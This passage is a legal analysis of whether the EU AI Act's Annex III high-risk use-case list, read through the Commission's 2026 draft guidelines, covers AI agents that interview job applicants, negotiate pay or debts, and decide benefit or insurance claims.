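# Can use-case risk categories in AI law cover autonomous agents?

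## Use-case risk lists and AI agents

Governments often rely on a use-case list to decide which artificial intelligence systems face the strictest rules. The list names uses in law, such as screening job applicants or judging whether a borrower is creditworthy. A company whose system serves a listed use must meet special duties, whatever technique the system uses, and companies whose systems serve other uses are mostly exempt. The most detailed list of this kind is in the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed in April 2021.

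At that time, the typical AI system in a hiring department or bank took a person's file and returned a score. Companies now also use AI agents, which can conduct the interview, negotiate the terms and carry out the decision. No court has ruled on whether the EU list covers such agents, because the list's duties do not apply until December 2027.

### The European list

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The top level is nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Next are high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use only if they meet a set of requirements. The third level is systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are talking to a machine. For all other systems, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct, as *Qualifying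 and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. General-purpose AI models, the large models on which most agents run, have a separate chapter, where duties depend on what a model can do rather than on its use, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains.

Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen wrote in answer to a *Parliamentary question* that the vast majority of AI systems fall outside the Act's main obligations. Whether an agent is classed as high-risk therefore matters more to its maker than almost anything else in the law.

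An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways under Article 6 of the Act. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law already requires an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices are an example. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems whose uses are listed in Annex III. If agents that interview, negotiate or make decisions are classified as high-risk, it will be under Annex III.

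Annex III lists 25 use cases grouped under eight broad areas. The areas themselves have no legal effect, and a system is high-risk under the annex only if its use matches one of the use cases.

| Area | Use cases | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | Recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Acting as a safety component in the water or electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | 4 | Evaluating learning outcomes |
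| Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment | 2 | Filtering job applications |
| Essential private and public services and benefits | 4 | Evaluating creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | 5 | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | 4 | Assessing the security risk that a traveller poses |
| Justice and democratic processes | 2 | Helping a judge to research facts and law |

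The list is exhaustive. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only a limited set of uses within each area counts, and the Commission can change the list only by delegated act, which lets it amend parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. A chatbot that answers employees' questions about holiday entitlement relates to employment, but it is not high-risk because no entry describes it. Article 6(3), known as the filter, exempts even a listed system if it does only narrow, preparatory or checking tasks and does not profile people.

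The European Commission published these guidelines on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Still, the draft is the best evidence of how regulators are likely to read the list.

A system is listed because of its intended purpose, which is the use that its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) gives it in instructions, marketing and technical documents. How dangerous the particular system is does not matter at this step. The legislator assessed the risk of each use in general, so a carefully built CV ranker and a carelessly built one start out in the same class. The European Commission reasons in the draft guidelines that the amount of human supervision does not affect whether a system is listed either, because a human reviewer cannot change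 what the system is for. Supervision can matter when the filter is applied, and human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems, but their providers must run a risk management system throughout the product's life. *High-risk AI systems*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this as a continuous, iterative process. Providers must also use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and draw up technical documentation before the system reaches the market. Other requirements cover logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some deployers, meaning organisations that use the system in their own work, must assess its impact on fundamental rights before they start using it and send the result to the market surveillance authority, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*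 (2026).

None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law known as the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The European Parliament's research service reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

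Under the Omnibus, a system that reaches the market before the delayed start date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors often replace the models underlying their agents, so how long agents stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators count a new model as a significant change.

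### Scoring systems and agents

A scoring system takes data about a case and returns a score, rank, class or recommendation for someone else to act on. For example, a firm that receives 400 applications for a job might use software that compares each CV with the advertisement and scores it from 0 to 100. A recruiter then reads the twenty highest-scoring CVs and telephones eight people. The software has a large influence on who gets a call, but only the recruiter deals with the applicants. Most of the European Commission's own examples of high-risk uses are scoring systems. Its overview mentions CV-sorting software, the scoring of exams, and credit scoring that prevents someone from getting a loan.

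An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, chooses its own actions, and uses tools or talks to people to carry them out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that set agents apart from other AI systems. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses outside tools such as databases, calendars and web browsers, and takes intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one. It also changes things outside itself, for instance by sending an email or making a payment, and adjusts its plan based on the results. In the firm with 400 applicants, an agent could write to all of them, question each one by chat, choose each question based on the last answer, book second interviews for some and send rejections to the others. The recruiter might see only the shortlist, or only the person hired.

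Agents of this sort differ from the CV ranker because they interview, negotiate and decide. An agent that interviews a person helps create the record on which it, or somebody else, will judge that person. An agent that negotiates tries to agree terms with someone whose interests differ from those of the organisation it works for. An agent that decides, rather than recommends, settles the outcome and puts it into effect, for example by sending a payment or a refusal letter.

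Systems that act over time can also fail in ways that a single score cannot capture. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers, set prices and managed stock, and did some of this competently. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and finished the month with a loss. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The sums were small, but the losses built up over many small dealings with people who had learned how to influence the agent, and checking one output at a time could easily have missed that.

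### Why the Commission sees no need for a new category

The AI Act does not define agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on its AI Act help desk, the European Commission takes the view that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The ban on harmful manipulation therefore applies to agents, as do the transparency rules if they talk to people and the high-risk requirements if they meet the test for high-risk status.

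Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and works out from its input what outputs to produce. Those outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent satisfies every element of this definition. The range of autonomy covers both agents that ask before each step and agents that never ask, and the emails and payments count as influencing an environment. The list of outputs doesn't include actions, but "such as" makes the list illustrative, and an agent that issues a refund has made a decision anyway.

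It is not settled that every agent counts as an AI system. Gardhouse and colleagues write only that most do. The news service MLex, in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the Commission's reply to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had raised the question of whether agents always qualify. The Commission itself qualifies its answer with "typically" and "usually", because people use the word "agent" for quite different things. The uncertainty concerns edge cases, such as a bare model with no interface. A finished product that a company sells to conduct job interviews is an AI system on any reading.

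*Mind The Gap* (2026) raises a different objection to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", arguing that an agent's autonomy is not a slider with settings. That may be fair as computer science, but it has little bearing on coverage because the definition includes systems at any level of autonomy.

The Commission calls its views "only preliminary". In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* that the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the risks agents pose. According to Uuk, the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, discussed agents as a possible subject for its advice in November 2026.

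The first two questions on the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* are whether the product is an AI system and what its provider intends it for. The definition of an AI system answers only the first. Even if the Commission is right on every point, an agent that meets the definition falls under the Act but may still carry almost no duties, because most AI systems carry almost none. Whether it carries more depends on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

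### Neutral about technique, written for judgements

Lawyers distinguish technology-neutral rules, which name a function, an effect or a harm, from technology-specific rules, which name a device, a technique or a form of output. "Systems that evaluate creditworthiness" is neutral because it covers a points table, a neural network and whatever comes after them. "Systems that calculate a credit score by machine learning" is specific, so a lender could leave its scope by changing the method. Neutral drafting is attractive because the law need not change each time the technology does. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) praises the Act's definition of AI as "future-proof and, quite surprisingly, technology neutral".

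The Omnibus gave the AI Act a new Annex XIV, a table of codes that national authorities use to record which kinds of AI an outside assessment body is competent to examine. One code covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This code affects only the assessment bodies. It does not make any agent high-risk, and the Omnibus left Annex III unchanged.

Annex III is technology-neutral. No entry mentions language models, machine learning or statistics. Two entries name a device, the polygraph, but add "or similar tools". Nothing in the list therefore excludes agents on the basis of the techniques they use.

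The verbs in the list make it difficult to apply to agents. Some form of "evaluate" or "assess" occurs in 13 of the 25 use cases, and "analyse", "filter", "classify" and "detect" also appear. These words describe forming a judgement about a person or a case, which is all a scoring system does, so the entries fit scoring systems with almost no interpretation. A smaller group of verbs is used for acts that change someone's position, namely making decisions about promotion or dismissal, granting or revoking benefits, and dispatching an ambulance, but the list never uses "interview" or "negotiate".

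This does not prove a gap, because an agent that interviews candidates in order to choose among them is evaluating them, even if most of the interaction is conversation. The draft guidelines also guard against splitting up the work. Where linked actions or components of an agentic system together serve a listed purpose, the European Commission would classify the whole as high-risk. The list fits less well where the conversation itself harms the person. Someone can come out of a negotiation with a bad bargain although the agent never rated them in any way the list describes. A regulator who looks for the listed verb may then find no entry, while one who looks at the area and the effect on the person may well want to find one. Much of the disagreement about agents and use-case lists is about which of these readings the text allows.

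### Listing, responsibility and fit

Critics who argue that the AI Act cannot handle agents may mean any of three problems, and evidence of one often does not support the others.

One problem is listing, that is, whether the system's use matches an entry.

Another problem is identifying the company that owes the duties. The Act puts most of them on the provider. Under Article 25, as the European Commission explains in the draft guidelines, a company that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk becomes a provider itself. As the Omnibus now words the article, the original maker then ceases to be the provider of that system, but must supply documentation and technical access unless it had clearly specified that its system was not for conversion to high-risk use. With agents, one company may train the model, another may build the agent, others may supply the tools, and the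 customer may write the instructions. Article 25 does contain a rule for moving the provider's role from one company to another, so *Mind The Gap* overstates the law when it argues that the legal separation between provider and deployer collapses in such composite systems. It is harder to establish as a matter of fact who gave the agent its purpose, and when.

The remaining problem is whether the duties make sense for an agent once they apply. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit agents badly, and that its rules on human oversight fit poorly with systems sold on their ability to work alone. Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements. If they are right, some agents are on the list but cannot lawfully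 be on the market. That would be a serious defect in the duties, or perhaps in the agents, but the list would still cover them.

Whether use-case categories can cover agents depends on whether the law lists the agents' uses and on who is responsible for what the agents do. How well the requirements fit agents is mainly a matter for the bodies that write the technical standards.

### Three agents

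Three examples, one for each activity, make the comparison concrete.

An employer buys a voice agent that phones every job applicant. The agent asks about experience, follows up on vague answers, summarizes each call and chooses who gets an interview with a person. Annex III explicitly lists recruitment as a use case, and Nannini and colleagues classify a recruitment agent that screens candidates by chat as high-risk.

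A lender uses an agent to contact borrowers who have missed payments. The agent asks what they can afford, proposes instalments, offers to write off part of the debt if they pay at once, and records what they agree to. The nearest entry on the risk list concerns evaluating creditworthiness, but the lender has already made the loan and the agent is collecting the debt.

The last agent reads a claim, asks for missing documents, decides whether to pay and orders the payment. A public benefits office or a private insurer might use it, and the list treats the two differently. For public benefits, the European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives a system that decides on grants as an example of a high-risk use. For insurance, the entry in *Annex III* covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance only, and does not mention claims.

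## What the text of the EU list catches when an agent interviews, negotiates or decides

Points 4 and 5 of Annex III are the entries on employment and essential services. Whether they apply to the recruiter's voice agent, the lender's collection agent and the claims agent depends on a few words in the text.

The Commission's guidelines on those words still seem to be a draft. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November covered a new draft template for rights assessments but no final guidelines. So the Commission may still reword or drop the passages that matter for agents. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

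### The wording of points 4 and 5

Entry 4(a) covers systems for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons" and names three tasks "in particular": placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Once someone has the job, entry 4(b) covers systems that make decisions affecting the terms of the working relationship, promotion or termination. It also covers systems that allocate tasks according to a worker's behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate workers.

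Point 5 has four entries:

- Entry 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate a person's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them.
- Entry 5(b) covers evaluating a person's creditworthiness or establishing a credit score, except to detect financial fraud.
- Entry 5(c) covers "risk assessment and pricing" in life and health insurance.
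- Entry 5(d) covers the handling of emergency calls, including the dispatch of ambulances, police and firefighters.

An agent that took an emergency call, questioned the caller and sent an ambulance would match 5(d) with hardly any interpretation, but the other entries require more.

Most entries on the list concern only natural persons, so they don't cover an agent that negotiates only with supplier companies. The European Commission counts sole traders and freelancers as natural persons. A lender's system that assesses a loan to a company isn't covered, even if it also assesses the owner who backs the loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

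### Readings that widen the entries

The European Commission reads "evaluate" as covering any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential, including "qualitative judgements derived from data inputs". An agent that ends each call by writing "explains things clearly, little experience with budgets" has therefore evaluated the applicant, as has one that writes 74 out of 100. It is enough for the evaluation to appreciably influence who gets the job, for example by moving some applications to the top of the pile.

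One of the draft's examples of a high-risk recruitment tool scores applicants' written or spoken answers in an online assessment and ranks the applicants for the interview stage. According to a footnote, the system could interact with applicants through an avatar. The European Commission classifies the system as high-risk because it scores and ranks applicants, whether or not it uses an avatar to collect their answers.

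For agents, the words "in particular" in 4(a) may matter more than any of the verbs, because the European Commission treats the named tasks as examples. A system can therefore fall under the entry by serving recruitment or selection in some other way. On this reading, recruitment begins when an employer looks for possible applicants and continues "until the conclusion of a contract", so it includes interviewing even though the list never uses that verb. The system must still bear on the substance of recruitment. In the Commission's view, a tool that only checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording does not, so the entry doesn't cover it.

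The European Commission reads "decisions" in entry 4(b) functionally, as any act or omission attributable to the employer that has material effects on the worker's contractual position or way of working. This includes both cases where the system acts alone and cases where a manager formally decides but relies heavily on its output. In two of the examples in the Commission's draft, the system carries out its own decisions. An online tutoring platform suspends a tutor's account for a month after three weeks of scores below 4 out of 5, and closes it permanently if the ratings stay low. A ride-hailing platform adjusts each driver's pay multiplier in real time. Entry 4(b) therefore easily covers an agent that makes decisions, provided the decisions are significant enough. Deciding who sits at which desk or when people take lunch within a shift is not.

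Human supervision does not narrow the list's coverage. A provider that invokes the filter can cite supervision to show that the system's task is minor, but the European Commission does not let providers exempt a system simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. If an agent picks the applicants to reject and a recruiter clicks "approve" on each letter, the recruiter's approval does not help the provider claim an exemption.

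### The filter and the profiling exception

To qualify for the filter in Article 6(3), a listed system must be intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files or sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing the wording of a promotion report that a manager has finished;
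- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that bear on a benefits case.

Two of these conditions apply only when a person has already finished the work. They hardly cover an agent that phones an applicant before anyone has formed a view, so the argument about agents is mostly about whether their tasks are "narrow procedural" or "preparatory".

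The European Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of a general requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and so does ranking them. A preparatory task must come before the assessment and have very little effect on it.

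The draft describes two chatbots that help a case handler in a benefits office. One retrieves facts on file, such as the applicant's age, and the European Commission would exempt it as long as the case handler has to review what it supplies. The other answers legal questions about the applicant's case, and it is high-risk even though the case handler remains responsible for the decision.

A listed system that profiles people loses the exemption, whichever condition it meets. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, including their performance at work, economic situation, reliability and behaviour. An AI system always meets the requirement of automation. Grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling if the system draws no conclusions from the grouping.

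The exception can apply in unexpected cases. In one of the draft's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's past hiring patterns, which would ordinarily fit the filter. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who hold the interviews. The European Commission considers this profiling, so the exemption does not apply. Agents are especially likely to fall under this exception, because many of them assess the person they are talking to and adapt to that assessment.

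The provider is the first to apply the filter to its own product. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, according to the European Commission. A market surveillance authority can later demand that reasoning, require compliance with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

### A hiring agent in four modules

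Suppose the firm with 400 applicants uses an agent with four modules. A scheduler offers each applicant a time for a phone call. An interviewer conducts the call, which lasts about fifteen minutes, and follows up on vague answers. A summariser turns the recording into half a page, and a ranker compares the summaries with the job description and picks the twenty best applicants.

Taken alone, the scheduler is clearly exempt. The draft includes almost the same product, a system that matches calendars, proposes interview slots and sends reminders, and the European Commission exempts it as a narrow procedural task because its purpose is purely logistical. The ranker is clearly high-risk, because it evaluates candidates and decides who goes forward, and it matches the draft's examples of high-risk tools almost exactly. It also profiles applicants, so it could not be exempt under any condition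 of the filter.

The summariser is harder to classify. No recruitment example covers one, but two from the benefits field come close. The European Commission exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a case handler, on the understanding that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It also exempts a system that transcribes and summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant, as long as the case handler is present and can check the summary. Nobody from the firm is present at the 400 calls. If the recruiters read only the half-page summary, the condition behind both exemptions is not met, and the summariser in effect determines what they know about each applicant.

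The draft has no close counterpart to the interviewer. It records the answers without evaluating them, which suggests a preparatory task, but it also decides what to ask. Its classification is best argued on its own, because when the ranker is included the answer is clear however one classifies the interviewer.

That is due to paragraph 75 of the draft, the rule on linked actions in agentic systems. The European Commission's test is whether the combined purpose or joint outputs of the parts materially influence a decision about an individual. If the whole influences key aspects of the decision, individual modules lose any exemptions they might have had. The scheduler, interviewer, summariser and ranker exist to decide which of the 400 people the firm will meet, so together they are one high-risk system, and the provider cannot sell three of them as unregulated tools.

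The draft gives two answers on whether the scheduler also comes under the high-risk rules. Under paragraph 76, procedural functions keep their exemption if they are genuinely separable and do not feed outputs that materially influence the case. An ordinary calendar tool that the firm also uses for staff meetings should therefore keep the exemption. Paragraph 90, however, denies the exemption to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning separability. It cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons and is irrelevant here. The European Commission presumably meant paragraph 75, which requires the linked actions to serve a high-risk purpose together. If that condition applies, the passages are mostly consistent, but the final version should state it.

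Whether booking is separable from assessment will often depend on how the system is built. If one language model books the calls, conducts them and keeps a memory of both, it may note that an applicant rescheduled twice, and that note may affect the summary. The booking function then feeds the assessment and is hard to call separable. If the booking tool passes on only a time and a phone number, the case for an exemption is good.

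An agent that interviews applicants by voice and infers enthusiasm or nervousness from how they sound could also fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, which takes precedence over a high-risk classification. An agent that interviews by chat and infers mood from the wording would not fall under the ban in the same way, because the European Commission does not count typed text as biometric data.

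All this assumes a product sold for hiring. If an employer directs a general-purpose agent to do the same work, a separate difficulty arises because the agent's provider may never have named recruitment as a purpose.

### An interview without a score

Suppose the firm removes the ranker and the summariser. The agent still phones all 400 applicants and asks follow-up questions of its own choosing, but its only output is a transcript. Recruiters read the transcripts and decide. The system is still used for "recruitment", so the provider would have to claim that the interview is a preparatory task to avoid the high-risk rules.

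The argument for treating the interview as a preparatory task is that such a task must come before the assessment, and here the assessment begins when a recruiter opens the transcript. The agent does not grade or recommend candidates. The European Commission contrasts preparatory systems with ones that produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, and a verbatim record is neither. The provider could add that the questions on an application form also determine what an employer learns about applicants, yet nobody calls the form an evaluator. Under the draft, a tool that merely presents factual information about candidates, without evaluative weight, may fall outside 4(a).

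However, the Act's recitals give indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples of preparatory work, and these tasks organise existing information. An interviewing agent produces new information, and its choices determine what that information is. Suppose two applicants both say they "helped run" a project. The agent asks one of them how large the budget was and moves on with the other. Only the first applicant's transcript then shows experience of managing money, and the recruiter can't recover the missing answer by reading carefully. It is hard to describe the possible impact of that as "very low", the standard the European Commission takes from recital 53.

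Adaptive questioning also looks like evaluation, because the agent has to judge whether an answer is vague and worth pursuing, even if it never writes that judgement down. If it is probing for reliability or skill, a regulator could go further and call this profiling, which would cancel the exemption. The provider would reply that profiling must aim to evaluate the person, while the agent aims to produce a complete record. The draft does not settle which description is right.

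An agent that asks every applicant the same ten questions in the same order and transcribes the replies does roughly what an online form does, so its provider has a good claim to the exception. The provider of an agent that steers the conversation probably doesn't, because the European Commission wants the exception read narrowly. Ending the call early when an applicant lacks a required qualification would weaken the claim further, since that amounts to filtering applications.

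If a fifteen-minute call produces around 2,000 words, 400 calls produce 800,000, which would take a recruiter reading 250 words a minute about 53 hours. Some firms would read every transcript, but many would soon ask for summaries, then for summaries with highlights, and each request would move the product closer to the system with the ranker. A provider that advertises such features has made them part of the intended purpose, even if its first customers left them off.

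How much an interviewer's choices change who gets hired is partly an empirical question, and field trials of AI interviews offer some evidence on it. But the law requires the provider to classify its system before putting it on the market, without waiting for that evidence.

### Bargaining over pay

None of the draft's employment examples involves a negotiation, so the answer has to come from the general readings.

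An agent that negotiates salary with a chosen candidate is probably high-risk. For example, it might offer her €38,000 a year and be authorised to go up to €42,000, while she wants €45,000. Entry 4(b) does not cover this negotiation, because it concerns the period after recruitment and selection. Entry 4(a) does if recruitment lasts until the parties conclude a contract, as the European Commission says, because she has no job until they agree on pay. An employer might object that the firm has already selected her and that 4(a) exists to protect access to work, not pay. But the Commission also justifies the entry by the power imbalance between employers and candidates and by how much employers know, and that imbalance rarely matters more than when the two sides discuss money. The filter is unlikely to apply, because settling someone's salary is neither procedural nor preparatory.

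4(b) applies more directly when the same agent bargains with an existing employee over a rise, because the European Commission lists pay among the terms of a working relationship. The functional reading mostly answers the objection that an agreement is not a decision because both sides consent to it. The agent's refusal to go above a certain figure is an act that is attributable to the employer and materially affects the worker, and omissions count too. The Commission cites EU case law in which a failure to promote is a legally relevant determination, and a refusal to raise an offer is not very different.

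Freelancers are a harder case. Entry 4(a) covers "access to self-employment", and the European Commission treats a platform that ranks self-employed tradespeople for customers as high-risk. But in a footnote it excludes systems that evaluate tenders or proposals, as long as they do not in practice select, exclude or evaluate the self-employed person behind the proposal. A purchasing agent that asks five freelance translators for quotes and negotiates each price down is evaluating offers, but it starts to evaluate the translators themselves if it also considers how promptly each one replied last time.

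The candidate may have an agent too. The draft excludes from 4(a) tools that candidates use to tailor a CV to a vacancy or to rank vacancies. The European Commission reasons that the candidate starts and manages the use of these tools, that the employer has no control over it, and that it takes place outside the recruitment process. In both examples, only the candidate sees the output. An agent that negotiates salary for her sends its output straight to the employer, so the examples do not quite cover it, and it is odd to place a salary negotiation outside recruitment. But the employer still has no control over her agent, and the purpose of protecting applicants from employers still applies, so her agent is almost certainly outside the list. Two agents, perhaps running on the same model, could then negotiate one salary, with the high-risk rules applying only to the employer's agent.

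### Loans, debts and household contracts

Entry 5(b) depends on the word "creditworthiness", which the European Commission defines as a person's ability and willingness to meet contractual obligations to pay. A negotiator usually wants to know the highest price the other person would accept, which is a different kind of willingness. An agent can learn a great deal about that price and use it without assessing whether the person will pay the bill.

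This distinction already appears in the draft's treatment of loan pricing. A system that only sets prices falls outside 5(b), even if it relies on a credit score from elsewhere, but one that assesses creditworthiness and prices the loan in a single integrated process falls within it. For example, a lender could buy scores from a credit agency and let an agent bargain with each borrower over the interest rate. The agency's scoring system would be high-risk but, on the European Commission's reading of pricing, the bargaining agent would not. If the agent asks the borrower about income and monthly outgoings and adjusts the loan to the answers, it is making its own creditworthiness assessment, and the pricing exemption no longer applies.

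That result is in some tension with paragraph 75, under which linked systems count as one. A regulator could argue that the agency's score and the lender's agent jointly influence a decision about one borrower. The counterargument would be that they come from separate providers, do separate jobs and are not configured as a single system. The outcome would probably depend on how closely the lender has integrated them. The type of loan also matters, because the European Commission does not regard loans for leisure and travel as essential services.

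The collection agent from the earlier example, which agrees instalments with borrowers in arrears, comes close to entry 5(b). It asks what the borrower can afford each month, and the answer bears on the ability to pay for what the European Commission calls "the credit granted". Taken literally, the definition of creditworthiness covers this. But the Commission explains that 5(b) is there because creditworthiness often determines access to essential services, and the borrower already has the money, which suggests that the agent falls outside the entry.

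The draft's examples also point towards exclusion. The European Commission leaves out systems that handle complaints after a loan decision and systems that monitor borrowers for early signs of default. But the monitoring example covers only internal prudential purposes, meaning the bank's management of its own exposure, whereas a collection agent talks to borrowers and changes what they owe. The agent is probably outside 5(b), though the definition makes the opposite view arguable. It falls inside if it can also roll the arrears into a new loan or extend a credit line after judging what the borrower can repay, because the Commission counts both as essential financial services.

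If the debt is owed to the state instead of a bank, a different entry covers the same conversation. Suppose a benefits office has overpaid someone and uses an agent to agree a repayment plan. Entry 5(a) covers systems used to "reclaim" essential benefits, so the agent is high-risk whether or not it judges anyone's creditworthiness. The same is true if the office hires a private collection firm to run the agent, because 5(a) includes those who act on an authority's behalf.

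The list treats rental and telecoms contracts much as it treats loans. The European Commission counts housing, electricity and telecommunications as essential private services. An agent that asks prospective tenants about their income and decides who can afford the flat is therefore evaluating creditworthiness for access to housing, which makes it high-risk. An agent that negotiates the rent with an accepted tenant matches no entry, and neither does a phone company's agent that offers a discount to customers who threaten to leave. The nearest example in the draft is a system that sorts customers to make personalised marketing offers, which the Commission excludes as long as the sorting plays no part in a creditworthiness assessment.

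The list thus covers a negotiating agent in employment fairly well. Elsewhere, it covers one mostly incidentally, when the agent also checks whether someone can pay. Where no entry applies, the Act's general ban on harmful manipulation could still cover an extreme case, but that ban is much harder to trigger.

### Benefits and insurance claims

An agent that decides on public benefits is the easiest of the three to classify. Entry 5(a) covers both evaluating a claim and acting on the result, and either is enough. According to the European Commission, a system that only evaluates eligibility is high-risk even if officials take every decision, and so is a system that only makes the award after officials have evaluated the claim. Approvals count as well as refusals, partly because an office that approves a claim by mistake may later demand the money back.

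The entry lists granting, reducing, revoking and reclaiming, but not denying. A lawyer reading it too literally could argue that refusing a first application is none of the four listed actions. The European Commission fills the gap with recital 58 of the Act, which mentions denial, and calls this a holistic approach. That reading is sensible, but it means that even the best-fitting entry depends on text outside the list.

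The limits of entry 5(a) depend on who pays and what they pay. In the European Commission's view, the entry does not cover tax relief, because tax relief is not a benefit or service as such. Claims by companies are not covered either. Fraud checks are covered, and a system that flags suspicious applications is high-risk even when a case handler takes over, because the flag can delay or suspend someone's payments. Unlike entry 5(b), 5(a) has no express exception for detecting financial fraud.

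The result is the opposite for private insurance, because the European Commission places claims management outside 5(c). Claims management includes checking whether a claim is valid and deciding how much to pay. The Commission accepts that the outcome might affect how people benefit from their health insurance, but considers claims management distinct from assessing risk or setting a price.

The draft itself contains an argument against this reading. The European Commission defines risk assessment in life and health insurance as evaluating a person's risk profile to determine whether to "offer, deny, revoke or deliver services", and paying for an operation looks very much like delivering a service. But the words "risk profile" count against treating the payment as risk assessment. An insurer assesses risk by asking how likely a person is to fall ill, whereas it handles a claim by asking whether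 the illness occurred and whether the policy covers it. The Commission therefore has the stronger argument on the text.

An insurer could therefore let an agent read the file, request documents, refuse the claim and send the refusal letter without taking on any high-risk duties under the Act. Consumer and data protection law would still apply, because the Act leaves them in place. If the agent also raised next year's premium or changed the cover in response to the claim, it would be pricing or reassessing risk, and 5(c) would apply.

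The contrast with the public sector can depend on how a country organises its health system. Entry 5(a) includes healthcare services and sickness benefits, and the European Commission also counts private-law bodies as public authorities if they perform services of public interest with special powers. A statutory sickness fund whose agent refuses to pay for long-term care is thus probably using a high-risk system, while a private insurer whose agent refuses an identical claim is not. Entry 5(c) does not cover car or home insurance.

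Under the May draft, the main variants of the three agents come out as follows.

| Activity of the agent | Nearest entry | Verdict | Word that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews applicants and ranks them | 4(a) | High-risk | "evaluate" |
| Interviews from a fixed script; recruiters read the transcripts | 4(a) | Probably exempt | "preparatory" |
| Interviews with questions of its own choosing; recruiters read the transcripts | 4(a) | Probably high-risk, open to dispute | "preparatory" |
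| Bargains with a candidate over starting pay, for the employer | 4(a) | Probably high-risk | "recruitment" |
| Bargains over starting pay, for the candidate | 4(a) | Outside | "recruitment" |
| Bargains with an employee over a rise | 4(b) | High-risk | "decisions" |
| Bargains over a loan's interest rate, using another provider's credit score | 5(b) | Outside, unless closely integrated with the scoring | "creditworthiness" |
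| Questions a borrower about income and sets the loan terms | 5(b) | High-risk, except for non-essential loans | "creditworthiness" |
| Agrees instalments on a private debt | 5(b) | Probably outside, open to dispute | "creditworthiness" |
| Agrees repayment of overpaid public benefits | 5(a) | High-risk | "reclaim" |
| Haggles over rent or a phone tariff | 5(b) | Outside, unless it judges ability to pay | "creditworthiness" |
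| Decides a claim for public benefits | 5(a) | High-risk | "grant" |
| Decides a claim on private health insurance | 5(c) | Outside | "risk assessment" |

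## Agents with no fixed purpose

Vendors sold the agents in the previous section for specific jobs, such as phoning applicants or deciding claims. Many companies instead sell general-purpose agents, which have no particular use until a customer types an instruction. The same agent can plan a business trip and rank job applicants. Annex III sorts systems by intended purpose, which the provider has to define before selling the agent, without knowing what customers will ask it to do.

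### The purpose that the provider states

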